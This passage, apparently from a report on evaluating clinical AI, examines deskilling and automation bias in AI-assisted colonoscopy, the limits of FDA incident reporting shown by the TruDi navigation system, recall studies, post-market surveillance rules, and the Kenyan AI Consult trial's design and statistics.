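The software helped only the less experienced doctors, and neither group did significantly worse after its removal than before its introduction. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after removal were 0.93 times the original odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range.

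The two results can both be right, because the Polish doctors still had the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after the software is removed, as one would expect if it came from a habit of relying on the boxes. Their trial also has weaknesses. Doctors judged polyp size by eye, and the less experienced group had more than a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

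Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection did not decline after the software was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this reassuring, though natural improvement over the three years could again have hidden some harm. Together, the studies fit a temporary loss of attention better than a lasting loss of skill, but none is good enough to rule out either.

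Even a lasting loss of skill might not matter if the software were always available and reliable. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth that new technology has often made old skills obsolete without doing harm. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, replied that AI needs long-term human supervision because its performance can change. His point is especially strong for colonoscopy, because a doctor can check an area the software has marked by looking at it, but she has to search the rest of the bowel herself to notice a polyp it missed.

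### What happens when the advice is wrong

Automation bias occurs while doctors are using the AI, whereas loss of skill shows up when they work without it. The two can reinforce each other, because a doctor who has lost skill is less able to spot the AI's mistakes. Experiments can measure automation bias directly by comparing how people perform when the AI's advice is right and when it is wrong.

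In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, participants diagnosed each examination before and after seeing the AI's verdict and a heatmap. Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

The students gained 4.4 points on average, which implies that the AI was right in about 62% of their readings. It made so many errors that they had good reason to be wary of it. If an AI were right 95% of the time, and its right and wrong advice had the same effects as in this study, students would gain about 12 points on average but lose almost 10 on the cases it got wrong. The loss could be larger in practice, because people who rarely see an error may stop checking.

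*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made a right decision ten times as likely (probably meaning ten times the odds), while wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI. The review also found that explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Simulations cannot show how often these effects occur with real patients. The sections on Kenya and Nigeria cover how clinicians handled language-model advice in live clinics.

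### What a study after release could measure

Developers can test for automation bias before release. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used difficult simulated consultations to measure doctors' diagnostic accuracy and their overreliance on a voice-based assistant. Loss of skill is harder to test then, because a trial for approval compares assisted with unassisted work over months and cannot show how years of assistance affect a doctor working alone.

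Longer follow-up of the same trial might not solve this. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* describes large studies such as ACCEPT as essential for finding out whether AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces cancer and deaths. But the Polish centres assigned patients by date, so the same doctors treated both groups. If using AI made those doctors worse at working without it, results in the comparison group would suffer, and that harm could look like a benefit of AI.

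Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. Researchers could randomly assign half the centres to start with the software and half without it, then swap the groups after a year or more. The centres using the software would switch it off on randomly chosen days. Comparing those days with ordinary days at the other centres in the same months would largely separate the software's effect on doctors' skill from changes in season, national policy and patients. If the loss of skill were permanent, however, doctors who started with the software would carry that loss into the second half, a problem that a trial without the swap would avoid.

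Such a trial would need about 3,400 unassisted colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%, and more to allow for differences between doctors. A registry such as Norway's Gastronet, which already collects results from routine colonoscopies, could make a trial of this size affordable. Switching the software off on some days is also easier to justify while expert panels disagree about whether doctors should use it.

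Trainees need a separate study, because someone who has always worked with the software has no earlier unassisted record for comparison. Researchers could randomly assign trainees to learn with or without the software, then test both groups without it at the end of training and again several years later.

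## The TruDi surgical navigation system: how faults are reported after release

During sinus surgery, a doctor works close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. The TruDi Navigation System has a screen that shows where the instruments are inside the patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, had sold the system for about three years when the company announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries involving TruDi before the change and at least 100 after it.

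The increase in reports is alarming, but it does not show that the AI made surgery more dangerous. The FDA relies heavily on such reports to monitor devices after release, but it is rarely possible to tell from them how often a device fails or why.

### The injuries and the lawsuits

The AI feature identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. The reports, which are unconfirmed, describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allege that the system misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

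Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph, who had her operation in June 2022, alleges that TruDi misdirected her surgeon. Donna Fernihough, who had hers in May 2023, alleges that Acclarent lowered its safety standards to rush the AI to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order keeps some of the supporting material private. The same surgeon, who had been a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, so the two cases are weaker evidence of a fault in the system than cases from two unconnected surgeons would be.

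Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the AI and any injury. Both suits were ongoing in February 2026.

Integra is right that the reports do not establish a cause. A navigation system must align the patient's head with an earlier scan, and a small alignment error makes every position on the screen slightly wrong. This can happen with or without AI. The feature Acclarent described plans a path, which is a different task from tracking an instrument. But AI could still have contributed, for example if the software mislabelled an artery or if the update introduced a fault into the older code. To determine the cause, investigators would need the software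 version, the system's logs and scans from after the operation.

### Who reports a fault, and to whom

The FDA keeps reports on medical devices in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main reporting rules. A manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, or five working days if it must act quickly to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

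Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions that harmed nobody. Doctors and patients may report problems but don't have to. The manufacturer therefore often hears about a near miss only if someone at the hospital chooses to mention it.

According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015), a report names the device and its maker, gives the dates of the event and of the report, and classifies the event as a malfunction, injury, death or "other". It also has space for a description of the event and the manufacturer's comments.

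Those comments usually come from the company's own investigation. There were at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors, which use AI to sort heart rhythms, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems, and had told the FDA that some came from "user confusion". That may be correct, but outsiders can't check because Medtronic declined to explain every case fully.

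### Why the number of reports gives no rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

Reports = operations × share of operations with a fault × share of those faults that someone reports

MAUDE records none of them. It received eight reports about TruDi in about three years, then at least 100 in about four years, so the yearly number rose roughly ninefold. That rise is too large to be due to chance, but several other things can explain it.

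| Possible explanation | Operations per year | Faults per operation | Share of faults reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider use | 9 times as many | Same | Same |
| Wider use and fuller reporting | 3 times as many | Same | 3 times as high |
| Less reliable system | Same | 9 times as many | Same |
| Much less reliable system, with poorer reporting | Same | 18 times as many | Half as high |

Each row shows the same ninefold rise. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool". If the marketing worked, surgeons would have used TruDi more often, and reports would have risen even if the system was as safe as before. Sales figures or a count of operations would help to test this explanation, and the manufacturer is best placed to supply them.

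The share of faults that people report also changes. A surgeon who damages an artery may blame the patient's unusual anatomy or her own technique and never suspect the navigation system. Once a device is in the news, doctors are more likely to suspect it, and patients and their lawyers may report injuries from years before. The TruDi count ends before Reuters published its investigation, so that article cannot have inflated it, though the lawsuits may have. Any rise after February 2026 will be harder to interpret. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident.

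### What reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues examined MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 on AI devices that the FDA had cleared through the 510(k) route. They linked 943 reports to 823 devices. Of those reports, 594 concerned just two products, a bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor. The researchers point out that those companies may simply be more diligent about reporting.

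No report gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. For medical devices in general, about 22% of reports lacked the date and 13% the occupation. The missing locations matter because an AI program may work well in one hospital and badly in another, and nobody can see such a pattern without knowing where the faults occurred.

The category of event was often misleading too. The only two reports classed as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor, and neither contained any sign that the monitor was involved. In another case, a heart scan analysis missed a patient's disease, and the company filed the event as an injury. It later traced the error to one of its human analysts. Conversely, the only two reports about a remote heart monitoring platform were classed as malfunctions, although in both cases the platform had failed to send emergency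 alerts.

Some AI errors do not fit the idea of a malfunction. Suppose a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and she turns out to be healthy. That isn't evidence of a fault, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If only 30 of 100 patients given an 80% chance have the disease, the program is badly wrong, but no single case reveals the problem. Reports on individual patients therefore can't detect poor calibration or the gradual drift that hospitals can chart for sepsis alerts. Doctors may also ignore a program they find useless, and nobody has to report that.

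The study covers only devices from the 510(k) route, and it cannot show how many faults went unreported. The researchers state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but the four most reported product types in their table account for only 82%.

Other counts differ widely. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found over 1,460 reports on AI devices for 2015 to 2024, about 92% of them malfunctions. Reuters found at least 1,401 for 2021 to October 2025. At least 115 of these, or about 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming, so many of the others probably concern the ordinary parts of the machine. The two totals cover different years and depend on how researchers match product names. The standard problem codes don't separate AI faults from faults in conventional code, because a single category covers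 all software faults.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (September 2026) proposes that hospitals investigate such cases themselves. It borrows from the meetings where doctors review deaths and complications without assigning blame. Staff from several professions would reconstruct how an AI error arose and spread, classify it and track the corrections. They would also review near misses and cases where the AI's role is plausible but uncertain, such as the TruDi injuries. These reviews could identify causes that can't be found from a database entry, but they still wouldn't show how often such cases occur.

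### What triggers a recall

The maker usually starts a recall after deciding that its product is defective or could harm people, and no set number of reports requires one. Under US rules, the maker must tell the FDA within ten working days if it corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health. The FDA can also order a recall if there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, but it seldom has to. A software recall may be an update that users install on site, without sending the product back.

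*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) is the source of the figures given earlier of 60 recalled devices and 182 recalls. The researchers checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They counted a recall once for every device it covered, so one fault in a family of products could count several times.

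About 43% of the AI device recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share reported for 510(k) devices in general. This is a share of recalls, not of devices, so it doesn't show that companies recall AI devices twice as often, which is what the wording in Reuters suggests. About 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall in their first year and 8.2% within five years.

The recalls may also have come early partly because the devices were new. A program cleared in 2023 could not have had a recall in its fourth year by November 2024, so early recalls make up a larger share of the total than they would in an older group. The comparison figure came from devices the FDA authorised between 2008 and 2017. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that follow-up was short for devices cleared after 2022.

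They also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty. Products from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. But large companies tend to sell more units, and faults are more likely to be found in widely used devices. The study did not adjust for how much doctors used each device. It also relied on public summaries, so some makers may have done validation studies that the summaries left out.

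A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), reported smaller numbers. It found that 43 of the 903 devices it followed had been recalled by August 2024.

| Study of the device's clinical performance | Devices | Recalled |
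|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

These raw figures suggest that devices with a clinical study were much less likely to be recalled, but the link weakened once the researchers adjusted for other differences among the devices. After adjustment, devices with missing information were 1.39 times as likely to be recalled at any given time as those with a study. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, or no difference. Ren and colleagues still count this as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher, a lenient threshold for a medical study.

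Whether a product included hardware mattered more. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a machine, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Many recalls of "AI devices" may therefore have little to do with AI. The two studies support asking for better clinical evidence before release, but neither shows that it would have prevented the recalls.

Ren and colleagues also compared MAUDE with safety notices from 18 European countries, which makers issue when they correct a product. They found 36 devices only in MAUDE, 25 only in the European notices and 16 in both. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither. The lack of a report in both sources is therefore weak evidence that a device is safe.

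### The duty to look for problems in Europe and Britain

American manufacturers must also track complaints and correct faults, but European law goes further by requiring manufacturers to look for problems. Under Article 83 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must actively and systematically gather data on its device's quality, performance and safety for as long as the device is in use. It must have a plan for doing so, and the effort should match the device's risk.

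For most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, the maker must also write a periodic safety report, every year for higher-risk devices and at least every two years for medium-risk ones. The report must include sales volume, an estimate of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. With these figures, a regulator could start to turn a count of incidents into a rate. For a device like TruDi, the figures would show whether reports had risen faster than use.

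The regulation also requires makers to tell the authorities about a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. They must report a serious incident within 15 days, a death within 10 days, and a serious threat to public health within two days.

Great Britain brought in similar rules on 16 June 2025. They require makers to run a surveillance system, look for trends and report serious incidents to the medicines and devices regulator, in most cases within 15 days. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

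Article 72 of the EU AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, and to use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. A maker of medical devices can build this monitoring into the surveillance it already does.

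The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in those products.

These duties address the main weakness of MAUDE, its reliance on somebody noticing a fault. But the maker still gathers and interprets most of the evidence about its own product, and it depends on hospitals to learn what happened to patients. Most of the periodic safety reports are not public, so independent researchers can't use them to calculate rates.

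### What the FDA has proposed

The FDA can already require more than incident reports for some devices. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) notes that the agency may require makers of high-risk products, such as automated insulin systems, to run studies after approval. The agency also required monitoring for the Sepsis ImmunoScore and later products of that type.

In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA warned that users may not notice when a device gets worse, especially if it works with little human involvement or makes predictions that a different doctor follows up later. It recommended a broader approach, in which makers track changes in patients, input data and the way people use the device, and plan how to correct problems and tell users about them.

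Under the draft, however, the FDA generally would not require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) application unless the rules for that type of device already call for one. Nearly all authorised AI devices have taken the 510(k) route. The agency can more readily require a plan for a new kind of device on the De Novo route, or as a condition of premarket approval.

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, with comments due by December, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some advocates of closer monitoring say the FDA needs new legal powers, while others think its existing ones are enough. Babic and colleagues propose that makers tell the agency every three months about significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which people use the device. Quarterly reports would suit software better than waiting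 for injuries, but a maker may not know that its customers' patients have changed unless it also collects data from hospitals.

The FDA would also need staff to examine any additional data. In early 2025, an FDA unit that tested AI devices, including for declines in performance over time, lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists, current and former staff told Reuters. The health department replied that the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

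The draft guidance received 48 submissions before comments closed in April 2025, according to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the agency's B-list, documents it would publish only as resources permitted. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, apparently without one. Even a final version would be non-binding advice to makers.

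## AI Consult in Kenya: a language model tested in a randomised trial

AI Consult is a program that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. It runs on GPT-4o, a large language model from the US company OpenAI. Penda Health, which operates 16 private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built it for its clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of academic training and a year's internship. AI Consult covers almost any patient complaint, unlike software for mammograms or colonoscopy.

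Penda and its partners tested AI Consult in an audit, a large comparison of visits and a randomised trial. *Nature Medicine* published the trial's results in mid-2026. Doctors who read the notes gave higher marks to clinical officers who had the tool, but the trial did not show that patients did better.

### An audit of 100 answers and a less favourable review

In the first version, launched in February 2024, an officer had to click a button to get comments on a case. Penda's quality team then scored the answers in 100 randomly chosen cases from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that the team found no harmful answers and gave 64 answers a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3. The team could not assess the remaining answer because the notes had too little detail.

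In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 cases from July to September 2024. They judged the advice actively harmful in 115 cases (7.8%) and saw a major safety concern in 37 of these. Penda's staff had found no harmful advice in an earlier audit of 99 answers. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, an audit of that size would find none only about once in 3,000 times, so the two groups probably applied different standards. Penda's staff may have been lenient about their own tool. The panel may also have been strict, since one reviewer raised ten of the 37 major concerns and many of the 37 were judgement calls.

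Officers fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 58% of those 115 cases, but the tool helped them remove or reduce only 22% of the risks in their original notes. The researchers concluded that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. That comparison is not quite fair, because some of the harmful advice endorsed a mistake the officer had already made, so she could "adopt" it by doing nothing, whereas to remove a risk she had to change her plan.

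Penda rebuilt the tool because officers often did not use it. It began rolling out the second version on 30 January 2025, the same day it advertised for the panel's reviewers, so their findings came too late to influence the decision to release it. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, but officers often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. The researchers warned that overconfident clinicians will underuse software that runs only when they request it.

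The second version checks every visit. Each time the officer finishes a section of the record, such as the history or the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o without the patient's name. Its instructions to the model include Kenyan guidelines and examples of good and bad notes. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can choose to open. A red warning covers the screen until the officer acknowledges it, but they can still ignore the advice.

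Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described one case in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and recommended checking his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

### The comparison of 39,849 visits

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it recorded alerts without showing them. Korom and colleagues, a team from Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, reported a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The table covers March and April, after officers had had a month to get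 used to the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits for each error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

These figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. They often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement was only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement does not create a difference between the groups, though it makes one harder to detect. A bias towards fuller notes could create one, because officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes. In a Nigerian study covered in the next section, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*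 (2026), reviewers who read the notes favoured AI-assisted plans, while doctors who saw the same patients found little or no improvement.

Part of the reduction in treatment errors may also have come from coaching rather than the software. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached the officers who had the tool and told each one how often she left red alerts unresolved compared with her colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew to 13%. Officers who know their employer is counting red alerts also have a reason to write notes that clear the alerts, whether or not they treat patients differently.

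Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit but could not reach about 60% of them. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Staff filed 12 safety reports, and Penda's reviewers found none in which the advice had caused harm. Two of the reports concerned deaths, one in each group, and the reviewers thought both patients might have lived if the officers had seen and followed the alerts. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart. AI Consult had raised several red alerts, but the officer could not see them because the tool ran silently in the comparison group.

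### How the trial worked

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe the randomised trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It began on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout period ended, and had enrolled 9,691 patients by 16 July. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to use the same record system with it turned off. They randomised officers instead of patients because what an officer learned from an alert could affect how they treated later patients. They offered no extra incentives to follow the advice.

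The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm or serious error, such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned each patient on days 3 and 14. Two physicians from a panel of six then independently judged whether each reported event was a treatment failure. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group the patient was in.

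The trial was more independent of the tool's suppliers than the earlier comparison, which OpenAI had funded and helped to analyse. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. Ethics committees and public authorities approved the research, but no regulator specified what evidence Penda needed before using the tool on patients.

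### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. On these raw counts, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI Consult. But the trial's main result, the adjusted odds ratio, was 0.77, which means 23% lower odds with the tool.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 of the AI group's patients but only 401 of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 of the AI group's and 585 of the control group's. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the group with more patients at those clinics will look worse. An example with invented figures for two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

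| | Control patients | Failures | AI patients | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) | 3,000 | 90 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3,000 | 60 (2.0%) | 1,000 | 15 (1.5%) |
| Both | 4,000 | 100 (2.5%) | 4,000 | 105 (2.6%) |

At each clinic the failure rate is a quarter lower with AI, but the combined rate is slightly higher because most of the AI group's patients went to Clinic A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The researchers' model avoids most of the problem by giving each clinic its own underlying failure rate. It also gives each officer a separate rate, so that one officer with unusually many failures does not dominate the result.

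The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the software's effect because it accounts for differences between clinics. It still does not establish a benefit, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, or between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because each clinic had only about 12 failures and the model behind the estimates pulls every clinic's result towards the average. Randomising officers separately within each clinic, as Penda had done in its rollout, would probably have made the groups more alike.

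Two features of the trial may have hidden a real benefit. Penda's standards were already high, and an older system of automatic reminders had helped raise its officers' adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. The trial also used much the same staff as the rollout, so some officers in the control group had probably been using AI Consult only days before. Korom and colleagues believe that officers learnt from using it. If those in the control group did, the difference between the groups would be smaller.

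### Better notes, and what officers did with red alerts

The panel also rated the quality of the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for completeness. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so GPT-4o may have written some of the better notes.

More specific measures of care barely changed. Among feverish patients, officers handled antibiotics correctly in 46% of cases without AI Consult and 42% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure and child malnutrition also showed no clear difference. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while GPT-4o cost 4 cents per patient, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the software.

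The panel separately reviewed the advice in 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 alerts, neutral in 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 31 and clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 11. It therefore rated 4.2% of the advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Because the panel looked only at red alerts, this figure doesn't measure how often AI Consult showed a green tick when the officer was making a dangerous mistake.

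Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' decision to follow or ignore the advice was unjustified in 716 cases. Officers ignored the advice entirely in only 232 cases, so they had followed at least some of it in at least 484 of those 716. Presumably the panel often thought they should have followed the rest.

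### How many patients a trial would need

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. Halving the difference between them roughly quadruples the number of patients.

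The formula assumes that patients are independent, but patients of the same officer have something in common. The researchers allowed for this by multiplying the total by a "design effect" of 1.5.

| Fall to be detected | Patients per group | Both groups, with design effect |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 7,000 |
| Treatment failure, 2% to 1.55% | 13,500 | 41,000 |
| Death or hospitalisation, 0.35% to 0.25% | 47,000 | 141,000 |

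The first row comes to about 7,700 patients after allowing for loss to follow-up, and the researchers aimed for 9,000. But that row assumes the failure rate is halved, which few changes to routine care achieve. Detecting a reduction close to the adjusted estimate, as in the second row, would take more than four times as many patients as they enrolled.

In the trial, 14 patients (0.30%) in the AI group and 17 (0.37%) in the control group died or were admitted to hospital. The total in the third row, which is for detecting a somewhat larger difference, is in line with the researchers' own estimate of more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, gave NPR a figure of about 139,000.

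Finding enough patients would be possible, since Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. Finding enough officers would be harder. The design effect is:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per officer, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes of one officer's patients are. With 90 patients per officer, a design effect of 1.5 implies that ρ is about 0.0056. If the 103 officers saw 141,000 patients, each would see nearly 1,400, and the design effect would rise to almost 9. One officer's patients, however many there are, can't provide more information than about 178 independent patients would. For all 103 officers, that limit is about 18,000 independent patients, far fewer than the 94,000 needed.

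At 90 patients per officer, the trial would need nearly 1,600 officers. Deaths and hospital stays may cluster less by officer than treatment failures do, which would reduce that number, but the trial would still have to expand well beyond Penda. After discussing the cost and practical difficulties, the researchers decided not to extend it.

### What "no related harm" can rule out

Reviewers judged that AI Consult caused none of the trial's serious adverse events. It could still carry some risk, and a simple calculation shows how high that risk could be.

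If a harm affects a share p of patients, the chance of seeing no cases in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, so the highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no harm is about 3/n (the rule of three). For the 4,693 patients in the AI group, that is about 1 in 1,560. At that rate, AI Consult could seriously harm about 250 patients a year across Penda's clinics. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the researchers would need about 30,000 patients with no related harm.

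Even these limits hold only if reviewers can tell when the tool caused a harm, which was difficult in the TruDi cases. Comparing all deaths and hospital stays in the two groups avoids that problem, but the result is imprecise. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have nearly doubled the odds of these outcomes without the trial detecting it.

Agweyu and colleagues write in the trial's summary that AI assistance "was safe", which is too strong. They caution later in the article that the absence of a difference does not show equivalent safety. Unlike the MASAI researchers, who studied breast screening, they had not set a non-inferiority margin. With MASAI's margin of 20%, AI Consult would have passed on treatment failure, where the upper limit was 8%, and failed on death and hospitalisation. Choosing a margin after seeing the results is not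 a fair test, but a future trial could set one in advance.

### Which outcome suits a tool that advises on everything?

Researchers testing mammography software can count cancers. Agweyu and colleagues say that what to measure for a general-purpose tool in primary care is still an open question, because no single disease captures the tool's value and a trial that measures serious outcomes often has to be too large to run. Each measure they used has a drawback.

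| Outcome | Result with AI Consult | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Death or hospitalisation | No clear difference | Very rare |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | No clear difference | Most patients recover whatever the officer does |
| Care for one condition | Few clear differences | Leaves out most patients |
| Quality of notes | Better | Good notes may not mean good care |
| Patient satisfaction | Same | Patients may like the wrong treatment |

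The 2025 comparison provides evidence of the last drawback. Among patients who received an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines. A tool that persuaded officers to stop prescribing needless antibiotics could therefore do worse on a measure of patient behaviour.

Treatment failure is a reasonable compromise as an outcome measure, but it makes the benefit of even useful advice hard to detect. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, pointed out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up with little treatment. Suppose a quarter of treatment failures result from mistakes the tool could catch, the tool raises an alert for half of them, and officers act on half of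 those alerts. Failures would then fall by a sixteenth, from 2% to 1.875%, and a trial would need about 190,000 patients in each group to detect the change, even before allowing for clustering.

Fourteen days is also too short to detect some benefits. If Njeri had sent the boy with the heart defect home, his cold would probably have cleared up within two weeks, and the trial might have counted the visit as a success.

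Researchers could concentrate on visits where advice is most likely to matter. They could record hidden alerts in the control group, as Penda did in 2025, and compare only patients whose visits triggered a red alert. In that study, diagnostic errors were 31% lower with AI Consult in visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 16% lower overall. But officers with AI Consult triggered fewer red alerts over time, so the flagged patients in the two groups might no longer be alike. Researchers would also have to decide when a hidden alert is too serious to withhold.

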